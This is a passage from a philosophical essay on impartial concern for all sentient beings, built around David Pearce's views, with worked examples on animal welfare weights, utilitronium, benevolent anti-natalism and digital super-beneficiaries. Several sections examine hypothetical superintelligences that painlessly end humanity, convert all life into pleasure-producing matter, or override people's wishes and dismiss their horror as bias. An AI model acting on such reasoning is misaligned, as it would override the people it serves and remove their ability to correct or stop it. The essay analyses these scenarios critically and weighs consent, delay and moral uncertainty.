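People who dislike the conclusion can reject one of its assumptions. If a vet has one dose of painkiller for two dogs in equal pain and doesn't mind which dog gets it, the second assumption implies that she must also be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving it to the dog on the left. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance, which two people might care about even though the dogs won't.

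The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The pig's utilities can be in any unit, like the cow's in Jill's sum, so "give everyone equal weight" means nothing until someone has chosen a unit for each creature. An observer who gave pigs almost no weight, or who favoured his own nation, would also satisfy every assumption. Harsanyi's argument from uncertainty about who one is doesn't supply the units either, because I need to know how a pig's life compares with a human's before I can decide whether to risk becoming a pig.

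Animals also make the first assumption harder to accept. A pig may prefer mud to concrete, but it probably has no preference between a 30% chance of mud and a certainty of straw, and a mosquito surely has none. The observer would have to get numbers for these animals from something else, such as the hedonic tone of their experiences.

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the utilities in the theorem represent which gambles a person would accept and may not measure well-being at all. Suppose two brothers each have a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first policy produces more total well-being (100 against 72), but the second produces more total utility (12 against 10).

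| | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's observer chooses the second policy, although it produces less well-being. So a non-utilitarian who thinks we should give priority to the worse off can accept everything Harsanyi proved.

Harsanyi's defenders say that how much a person would risk for something is our best guide to how much good it does them, and that we have no separate measure of that good. Pearce can't easily say this, because he thinks hedonic tone is a quantity in nature that doesn't depend on which gambles people accept. He therefore needs another reason to believe that we should add up hedonic tone itself rather than its square root.

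### Many lives in one sum

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarianism is wrong to add up everyone's utility because doing so doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone who suffers for another's benefit isn't compensated. Rawls thought utilitarians overlook this because they imagine a sympathetic spectator who takes on everyone's desires and satisfies as many as he can, as if they were all his own, and Pearce's superintelligence would literally take on and satisfy desires in this way.

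Ben-Moshe argues that Smith's spectator doesn't merge different people's interests, because he considers each person's interests within that person's own perspective. The spectator can perhaps say that a trade is unfair to the person who bears the losses, even when the gains are larger.

Utilitarians have replied that adding people's interests together doesn't mean confusing the people. If a vet gives her last dose to the dog in more pain, she needn't think that both dogs are one dog. Harsanyi's proof doesn't mention a spectator who merges anyone either. (Someone who accepts open individualism would say that there is only one subject to compensate anyway.)

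The alternatives also have problems. One is to compare complaints individually and act on the strongest, however many weaker ones there are on the other side. This protects the one person who would suffer terribly for everyone else's convenience, but it also means saving one man from a broken leg instead of a million people from broken fingers. Rawls was right that a total doesn't show who bears the losses. An agent that knew everyone's experiences would know who bears them, but it would still have to decide how much that matters.

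### A farmer, a pig and a mosquito

A farmer has to decide where to keep his pig. Policy A is to keep it in a narrow crate, which saves him a good deal of work. Policy B is to let it into a yard by a pond. This saves him a little less work, and he will crush a mosquito there.

We measure his gains on a scale where 100 is the best a human can feel. The crate makes the pig feel 40% as bad as a pig can feel. We don't know how that compares with human suffering, so we multiply that figure by $k$. If pigs can suffer as intensely as humans, $k$ is 1, and if only a hundredth as intensely, it is 0.01. The mosquito loses 1 unit on the human scale, which is probably an overestimate.

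| | Farmer | Pig | Mosquito | Total | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (crate) | +6 | −40k | 0 | 6 − 40k | 40k |
| Policy B (yard) | +5 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

An agent that wants the highest total chooses the crate if $6 - 40k$ is greater than 4, which means $k$ is below 0.05. An agent that only wants to minimise suffering chooses the crate if $40k$ is less than 1, which means $k$ is below 0.025.

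If $k$ is 0.01, both agents choose the crate, and if it is 0.1, both choose the yard. But if it is 0.03, the first agent chooses the crate and the second chooses the yard. Neither is biased towards humans, since both would choose the same way if the pig and the farmer swapped places and kept the same numbers. They agree about how everyone feels but disagree about whether the farmer's convenience can make up for the pig's distress.

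Both agents' choices depend partly on whether the mosquito feels anything. If it feels nothing, Policy B has a total of 5 and causes no suffering. The first agent then chooses the crate only if $k$ is below 0.025, and the second chooses it only if the pig also feels nothing.

A third agent might follow the advice to act on the strongest individual complaint. With one mosquito, it agrees with the agent that minimises suffering, because each policy hurts only one creature. Now suppose that the yard would kill a hundred mosquitoes and that $k$ is 0.5. The crate causes 20 units of suffering and the yard causes 100, so the agent that minimises suffering chooses the crate. The third agent chooses the yard, because the pig's complaint is 20 and no mosquito's is more than 1.

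So the farmer can't work out what to do from impartiality alone, or from knowing exactly how the pig feels. Pearce seems to recognise something like this in a comment on HedWeb, where he asks whether classical, negative and preference utilitarians could work out a compromise that none of them would think ideal. They wouldn't need a compromise if understanding other creatures' experiences were enough to settle their differences.

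Pearce might reply that anyone who really felt the pig's distress would see that saving the farmer some work could never justify it. That would support the agent that minimises suffering, at least when the distress is severe. But as with the torturer and his victim, feeling both experiences isn't enough to weigh one against the other.

### How much can a pig feel?

Several groups have tried to estimate numbers like $k$. Bob Fischer and his colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made the most ambitious attempt, publishing estimates in 2023 and the book *Weighing Animal Welfare* in 2024. They compared species by welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst an animal can feel, with the human range set to 1. They listed about ninety possibly relevant traits, such as anxiety-like behaviour and learning from pain, looked for evidence of each trait in each species,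 and combined the results using several models. They also allowed for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

Their middle estimate was 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp. The range for pigs ran from 0.005 to 1.031, which includes both of the farmer's thresholds, but the farmer can still decide. If $k$ has an even chance of being at least 0.515 and can't be negative, its average is at least 0.2575. The crate then has an expected total of at most 6 − 10.3 = −4.3, compared with 4 for the yard. The expected suffering is at least 10.3 for the crate and 1 for the yard, so the first two agents should both let the pig out.

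This is only as good as the estimates. An animal with half the traits on a list needn't feel half as much, and the traits may not be equally important. Counting nerve cells gives a very different answer. A pig's brain has about 2.2 billion of them and a human's about 86 billion, which would make $k$ about 0.026, just inside the region where the two agents disagree. Fischer's team argues against relying on such counts. Pearce also gives a reason to doubt them. Our most intense experiences, such as agony and blind panic, are among the most ancient, while abstract thought hardly feels like anything. This counts against the common assumption that experience gets more intense as brains get more advanced.

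Heather Browning explains why it is hard to compare how much two animals suffer in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023). If one pig's stress hormones rise twice as much as another's, it may be suffering twice as much, or its glands may simply respond more strongly to the same suffering. We can assume that two pigs' bodies work in much the same way, but this assumption is shakier for a pig and a human, and hard to defend for a pig and a mosquito.

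Even averaging over the uncertainty can go wrong. Brian Tomasik, who also wrote as Alan Dawrst, has drawn attention to a puzzle that the same farm illustrates. Suppose pigs are equally likely to feel as intensely as humans ($k$ = 1) or a hundredth as intensely ($k$ = 0.01). The average $k$ is 0.505, so the crate's expected total is 6 − 20.2 = −14.2. The yard's is 4, so the yard ranks higher.

Now measure everything in pig units instead. A human unit is worth either 1 or 100 pig units, which is 50.5 on average:

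- crate: 6 × 50.5 − 40 = 263
- yard: 4 × 50.5 = 202

The crate now ranks above the yard, although the probabilities haven't changed. The agent that minimises suffering also switches its choice, since the crate now causes 40 units of suffering and the yard causes 50.5.

Humans could avoid this problem by using human units, which seems sensible because we know our own pain by having it and can only guess at the pig's. But a pig that could make the same calculation would have an equally good reason to use pig units, and an impartial agent has no species of its own to start from. If the agent knew the true value of $k$, it would get the same answer in either unit. This may be the best practical reason to want the kind of knowledge that Pearce describes.

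## What an impartial superintelligence would do with the world

An impartial agent that could rebuild a planet might make decisions that don't suit humans as they are now. People who worry about AI usually hope for "human-friendly" superintelligence, but Pearce thinks that phrase may one day sound as bad as "Aryan-friendly". He says that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who can't yet talk, and he wonders whether a godlike mind would judge meat-eaters more kindly than humans judge serial killers of children. He therefore takes "friendly" to mean friendly to sentience.

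Pearce points out that under some value systems, even a universe of paperclips would be friendly to sentience. For example, the philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Nobody would suffer that harm in a universe of paperclips, because nobody would come into existence there.

The table gives invented figures for the happiness and suffering a planet would contain each year in four possible futures. A classical utilitarian wants to maximize happiness minus suffering, while a negative utilitarian wants only to minimize suffering.

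| | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life as it is | 100 | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| Life with everyone's mood raised | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Utilitronium | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| No life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Utilitronium, also called hedonium, is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A classical utilitarian ranks it far above everything else, while a negative utilitarian has no preference among the last three futures. A preference utilitarian would have to ask the inhabitants what they want, and most of them would probably choose the second.

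### Raising everyone's mood

People tend to drift back to a usual level of mood, their hedonic set-point, after good or bad luck. Pearce wants to raise it by genetic engineering. Suppose a woman's moods run from −10 to +10, a toothache puts her at −6, and a visit from a friend puts her at +5. If every mood rises by 21 points, the toothache puts her at +15 and the visit at +26. She still prefers the visit by 11 points and still has a reason to see the dentist, but her worst mood is now +11, which is better than her previous best.

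Pearce calls this life on "gradients of bliss". He thinks uniform bliss would make intelligent action impossible, because nothing would feel better or worse than anything else. It is uncertain whether a smaller pleasure could protect people from harm as pain does. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even when they know the dangers. However, they lack the warning signal as well as the suffering, and the woman in the example would still have the signal.

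This future is attractive because people with very different values could accept it. Someone who preferred Mozart to pop music could go on doing so. Pearce thinks Buddhists, followers of Aristotle and people who base ethics on duty could all support it, as long as their ethics doesn't require involuntary suffering to continue.

But a future that many theories allow may not be the one any of them ranks highest. A classical utilitarian agent would give up 999,000 units a year by choosing raised moods over utilitronium. Pearce asks why anyone would "lock in" mediocrity when something sublime is available. He is arguing that moods should keep rising after suffering has ended, though he concedes that this would be less urgent than ending suffering. A classical utilitarian could ask the same question about keeping people instead of making utilitronium.

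### Lions, gazelles and frogs

In his comments on HedWeb, Pearce takes seriously the idea that a superintelligence would practise "high-tech Jainism". Jainism is an Indian religion that forbids harming living things, and some of its monks sweep the ground in front of them to avoid treading on insects. The comparison is slightly misleading, because this rule mainly limits the monk's own actions and doesn't require him to stop a lion from killing a gazelle. An agent that weighs interests by their strength has as much reason to save the gazelle from a lion as from a hunter.

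Pearce accepts this and argues in *Reprogramming Predators* (2009) that humans should eventually phase out predation. Humans would let predators die out or alter their genes so that they no longer hunted, and would use contraception to stop the remaining animals from multiplying until they starved.

Predators may be a smaller part of the problem than early death. If a frog produces 1,000 tadpoles in her lifetime and the population is stable, on average about two of them survive to breed. Suppose that each survivor's life is worth +50 and that each of the other 998 lives is worth −0.2, because it is short and ends badly:

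$$2\times 50-998\times 0.2=-99.6$$

If tadpoles feel nothing, the total is +100. So whether nature contains more suffering than happiness may depend largely on what very small animals feel, which nobody knows.

The usual objection to intervening in ecosystems is that people don't understand them well enough and would make things worse. This is a good reason for humans to be careful, but a much weaker one for a superintelligence. Another objection is that wilderness is valuable apart from how any animal feels. This is a disagreement about what is valuable, and a person can hold this view while weighing every animal's interests equally.

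### Turning matter into pleasure

If pleasure is the only good, and it is equally good wherever and whenever it occurs, then any matter that could be producing more pleasure is being wasted. This applies to people as well as empty planets, since the human body is very unlikely to be the best possible way of turning matter into pleasure. Pearce therefore thinks classical utilitarians seem committed to a "utilitronium shockwave" that spreads across the universe, eliminating all existing life and presumably all intelligence that isn't needed to spread it.

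Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a genie that will enforce any moral theory throughout the universe, exactly and for ever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each reliving the most pleasant experience possible. They also consider a machine that maximises the satisfaction of human desires. Since people's desires conflict, it may find it easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

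The genie is dangerous partly because it takes instructions literally and has no common sense. Pearce's superintelligence would know exactly how horrified people were by its plans. But if it thought only pleasure and suffering mattered, it would treat their horror as brief suffering to weigh against billions of years of bliss.

Pearce isn't sure what form utilitronium would take. A few planet-sized minds with sublime experiences might be better than trillions of tiny pleasures. He also suggests that, for the foreseeable future, the best use of utilitronium might be to power the reward systems of happy living creatures. Humans would much prefer this, but a classical utilitarian would accept it only if it produced more pleasure in the long run.

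Pearce distinguishes this from wireheading, the direct stimulation of one's own reward centres. A wirehead doesn't want to convert anyone else, just as heroin addicts don't try to addict the whole world, whereas a civilisation would spread utilitronium deliberately. Pearce also thinks natural selection works against wireheads. Humans who spend their lives in artificial bliss don't raise children, and superintelligences that did the same would lose out to others that expanded. But this argument also counts against utilitronium, because a civilisation that spent its resources on bliss would probably expand more slowly than a rival that spent everything on expanding.

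On HedWeb, Pearce "(very) tentatively" predicts gradients of intelligent bliss, but thinks some kind of utilitronium shockwave is plausible in the end. He expects superintelligence to come from biological humans, which makes gradients of bliss easier to believe. He says that if he expected it to come suddenly from software, and didn't want to become utilitronium, he might regard AI researchers who are classical utilitarians as a severe threat to human existence.

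He also sketches a compromise in which living creatures with raised moods keep our region of the universe and hedonium fills the space around them. Negative utilitarians wouldn't mind, because nobody would suffer. Most preference utilitarians wouldn't mind either, and classical utilitarians would get nearly everything they wanted.

### A benevolent case for non-existence

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a negative utilitarian ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity would have a duty to do so. Muehlhauser and Helm expect that a machine that aims only to minimise human suffering would painlessly destroy humanity.

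Raised moods and no life both have a negative score of 0 in the table, but such an agent also has to count the suffering that occurs before either is reached. If it takes 300 years to abolish suffering through biology, and suffering falls steadily from 60 units a year to zero, the total will be 9,000 units. Painless destruction tomorrow would avoid almost all of this, so raising moods, though gentler, scores worse.

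Pearce, who describes himself as a negative utilitarian, thinks that idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than people who hate it. He says that, unless human nature changes, compassionate negative utilitarians with the right technical skills might well act on their beliefs. He considers classical utilitarianism a threat too, because its followers would still have a duty to convert the universe to maximize happiness after suffering was gone, when negative utilitarians would have no further duties.

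Pearce also argues that humanity must survive and become superintelligent if anyone is to look after sentient beings elsewhere in the universe. This gives humans a reason not to destroy themselves now, but it wouldn't give an existing superintelligence a reason to keep humans, because the superintelligence could look after those beings itself.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described how a machine might reach a similar conclusion out of kindness. The argument of Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, runs:

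1. A superintelligence shares our values, including our wish for everyone to be happy, and knows more about us than we do.
2. It finds that sentient creatures suffer and fail to get what they want much more often than they realise, because evolution has made them deceive themselves.
3. It also finds that suffering isn't just the reverse of happiness. Suffering demands change urgently, and the sufferer loses control.
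4. It concludes that we value reducing suffering even more than we value increasing happiness. We dimly recognise this when we think it more urgent to help someone in misery than to make a contented person happier.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. So it would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth if they never existed.

Humans can't accept this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, a drive to go on living almost no matter what. He doesn't predict that any of this will happen, and he expects people would go to war with such a machine. He also points out that anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to create new people, generally don't want to kill anyone. They want people to stop having children so that humanity ends peacefully. The machine doesn't need to discover any moral facts, since it is only trying to make our existing values consistent.

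Metzinger admits that the second step may be false, or that we could make it false. In what he calls "Scenario 2", the machine helps people to change their brains so that their lives are worth living, which is very close to what Pearce wants. If people can live without suffering, an agent that wants to minimise suffering has no reason to prefer that they don't live. Metzinger answers that we would still be surrounded by suffering wild animals. He thinks even a superintelligence probably couldn't free them from suffering, though Pearce disagrees.

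The fifth step also doesn't give enough support for the sixth. Nobody can enjoy or suffer from not existing. Someone can think reducing suffering is more important than adding happiness and still think it good to start a life with great joys and a few headaches. To reach the sixth step, Metzinger's machine must either hold the stronger view that missed happiness doesn't count against non-existence at all, or find that nearly every life contains too much suffering to be worth starting.

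Gloor, another researcher who replied to Metzinger, agrees that reducing suffering is extremely important. But *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* objects that Metzinger considers how people feel and leaves out their goals. For example, a novelist might be miserable at her desk most mornings and still choose the same life again. She may be mistaken about how good her life is if only feelings count, but a record of her moods can't show that she is wrong if her books count too.

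Gloor's main objection is that there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. If the machine learns our values from our choices, it will never conclude that we are biased in choosing to live. If it tries to work out what better-informed, more consistent versions of us would want, someone has to decide how it should resolve our inconsistencies. The designers therefore partly determine whether the machine can reach Metzinger's conclusion. They could also forbid that conclusion in advance, but then they would be refusing to consider whether their wish to survive might be a bias.

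Pearce's superintelligence wouldn't need this teaching. But it would feel people's wish to go on living as well as their suffering, and it would still have to decide whether to respect that wish or treat it as a bias.

### Minds that need less to be happy

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers machines that would have stronger moral claims than any human. A "super-beneficiary" gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A "super-patient" has greater moral status, so its interests count for more even if they are no stronger than a human's. Pearce's version of impartial concern weighs interests by their strength alone, so it allows for super-beneficiaries but not super-patients.

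One reason to expect super-beneficiaries is speed. A digital mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would live through a year in about 32 seconds. Suppose that such minds get 1,000 units of well-being from resources that would give a human one unit. Each time an impartial maximiser moves those resources from a human to a digital mind, total well-being rises by 999 units. Even with no prejudice against humans, it will keep doing this until they have nothing left, unless the digital minds start to benefit less from each addition.

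Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise might give each side nearly all of what it wants. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. To a utilitarian, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the second, though a strict maximiser would still prefer the second. Humans might like the third option nearly as much as the first, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% would be an enormous amount.

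The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that we should probably create such minds if adding happy people to the world is good. On views that deny this, it may depend on whether the new minds would benefit those who already exist. Someone can treat all existing beings impartially and still think that a mind nobody has created has no claim to be created. An agent that held this view would have good reason to make existing creatures happier but no reason to replace them with happier ones, which would remove much of the case for utilitronium.

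Another post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One machine might benefit a million times as much as a person, or a million machines might each benefit as much as one person. A utilitarian treats these cases alike. But an agent that acts on the strongest individual claim would favor the single machine over a human, and wouldn't favor the million machines over a human just because there were more of them.

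Pearce doubts that any digital computer could be a super-beneficiary, because he thinks it would feel nothing. But the blissful descendants he expects humans to have would raise the same problem for him if they got far more happiness from a given amount of energy than their unenhanced neighbours did.

### Leaving humanity a galaxy

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discusses two instructions that people might give to a machine that knows more about ethics than they do. They could tell it to do what is morally right, or to do whatever humanity would most want among the morally permissible acts. The second instruction is better for humans if morality lets people favour themselves to some extent. It doesn't help if classical utilitarianism is true, because then only the best act is permissible.

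Bostrom considers letting the machine turn everything into hedonium except the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish. The machine would still use about a hundred billion other galaxies to maximise pleasure. He is inclined to prefer this option. He admits that it doesn't give morality absolute priority, but he thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

A strong classical utilitarian reply is that the other galaxies are full of hedonium whichever option Bostrom chooses, so his choice affects only the Milky Way, where he gives up nearly all the possible happiness. Similarly, saving ninety-nine swimmers doesn't justify a lifeguard in letting the hundredth drown. But the proportion of galaxies turned into hedonium does matter if the preserve is a bargain between people with different values, because each side then gets most of what it wants.

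Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a machine work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Many people who want cheap eggs, for example, might want something different if they knew what a hen's life was like. The machine would act only where people's improved wishes agreed.

Pearce doubts that anyone could carry out this proposal. People who agreed to it would interpret it differently, so they would first need another procedure to reconcile their interpretations. Many of their deepest beliefs are also false or contradict one another. And if people are really seeking pleasure, as he suspects, their improved wish might be to become utilitronium, the kind of outcome the proposal was supposed to avoid.

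The last objection is less serious than the first two, because if everyone would choose utilitronium after learning more and thinking it over, it is much less clear that the machine would wrong them by providing it. Yudkowsky's machine can avoid imposing a controversial answer by doing nothing, but that leaves the hens in their cages. Pearce's alternative, raising everyone's mood, doesn't require people to agree about anything else. But he concedes that neither plan is likely to be practical if superintelligence arrives very soon.

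In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Adrià Moret proposed a different change, a "sentientist" version that would directly include all sentient beings, such as animals and any digital minds that can feel. Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the original version already includes animals if people would want that once they knew more, but this makes the animals depend on human goodwill. If people's improved wishes included little concern for hens, the machine could allow suffering on an enormous scale. Slaves would likewise have had good reason to object to a procedure that consulted only their owners, even very thoughtful ones.

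It is much harder to say what a hen would want if it knew more and thought faster. A hen that understood economics would be so unlike ordinary hens that its wishes might have little to do with what is good for them. Digital minds raise another problem, because anyone who could copy them might be able to gain influence over the result by making a trillion that agreed with him.

### Is the horror only bias?

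Most people are appalled by the idea of becoming utilitronium. Muehlhauser and Helm take reactions like this as evidence that pleasure isn't the only thing people value. Pearce asks whether a posthuman superintelligence would respect "human conceptions of absurdity". Many slaveholders were also appalled by the thought of losing their privileges, but their reaction wasn't a good argument for slavery.

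One way to test for bias is to take humans out of the example. Suppose a machine reaches a distant planet where intelligent octopuses write poetry and raise their young, and turns them all into utilitronium. Many people would still think it had done something terrible. Partiality to their own species can't explain that reaction, though a wider bias in favour of minds that have projects and friends could. If people think humans should refuse to share resources with happier machines, but wouldn't let octopuses refuse, that looks much more like partiality to their own species.

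The argument from equal weight for equal interests to utilitronium also assumes that only pleasure and suffering matter, that creating new happiness is as good as making existing creatures happy, and that any act is permissible if it produces the best total. A person can reject any of these assumptions without favouring humans. The octopus example is therefore evidence against impartially maximising pleasure, but not against impartial concern. It is a bigger problem for Pearce than for most defenders of impartiality, because he believes that nothing matters without pleasure or pain.

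### Reasons to hold back

An impartial agent might know every fact about experience and still be unsure which moral theory was right. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to classical utilitarianism and a 10% chance to a theory on which converting people without their consent is a grave wrong. If it multiplies each theory's stakes by its probability, the huge amount of pleasure possible under utilitarianism will probably outweigh everything else. Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament instead, in which each theory has seats in proportion to its probability and the members bargain. With 10% of the seats, the second theory's members could probably secure at least one galaxy, since the majority would give up so little.

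Uncertainty is also a reason to wait, because the agent couldn't undo the conversion of every living thing into utilitronium. If utilitronium would last ten billion years, a thousand-year delay would lose one ten-millionth of its value, ignoring any resources that went out of reach in the meantime. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of choosing correctly by more than one ten-millionth.

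This reasoning may not persuade the full-spectrum superintelligence Pearce describes, because it might have no moral doubts left once it had felt everything. The closer his theory of knowledge is to being correct, the less reason such a mind has to be cautious.

Rights are another possible reason for restraint. An agent can be impartial by giving everyone the same protections rather than by maximizing total happiness. Such an agent would refuse to convert one unwilling person, however much pleasure others would gain, and would protect an octopus or a digital mind in the same way. Classical utilitarians would object that this forgoes an enormous amount of happiness. It does, but if that happiness would have belonged only to beings who never existed, it is hard to say whom the agent has wronged.

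Requiring consent would rule out much of what people fear while still allowing a superintelligence to offer higher moods to anyone who wanted them. It would have to ask first. If it raised a man's mood without asking, he would probably be delighted afterwards, but it could have made him just as delighted about almost anything. If it turned him into utilitronium, he would no longer exist to be asked.

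Animals can't give consent in this way. A vet who treats a frightened dog acts in its interests without its agreement, and nobody thinks she should leave it in pain. A superintelligence could treat gazelles the same way, by curing their diseases and limiting how many are born only to starve. The lion is a harder case, because removing its desire to hunt would benefit the gazelle much more obviously than the lion.
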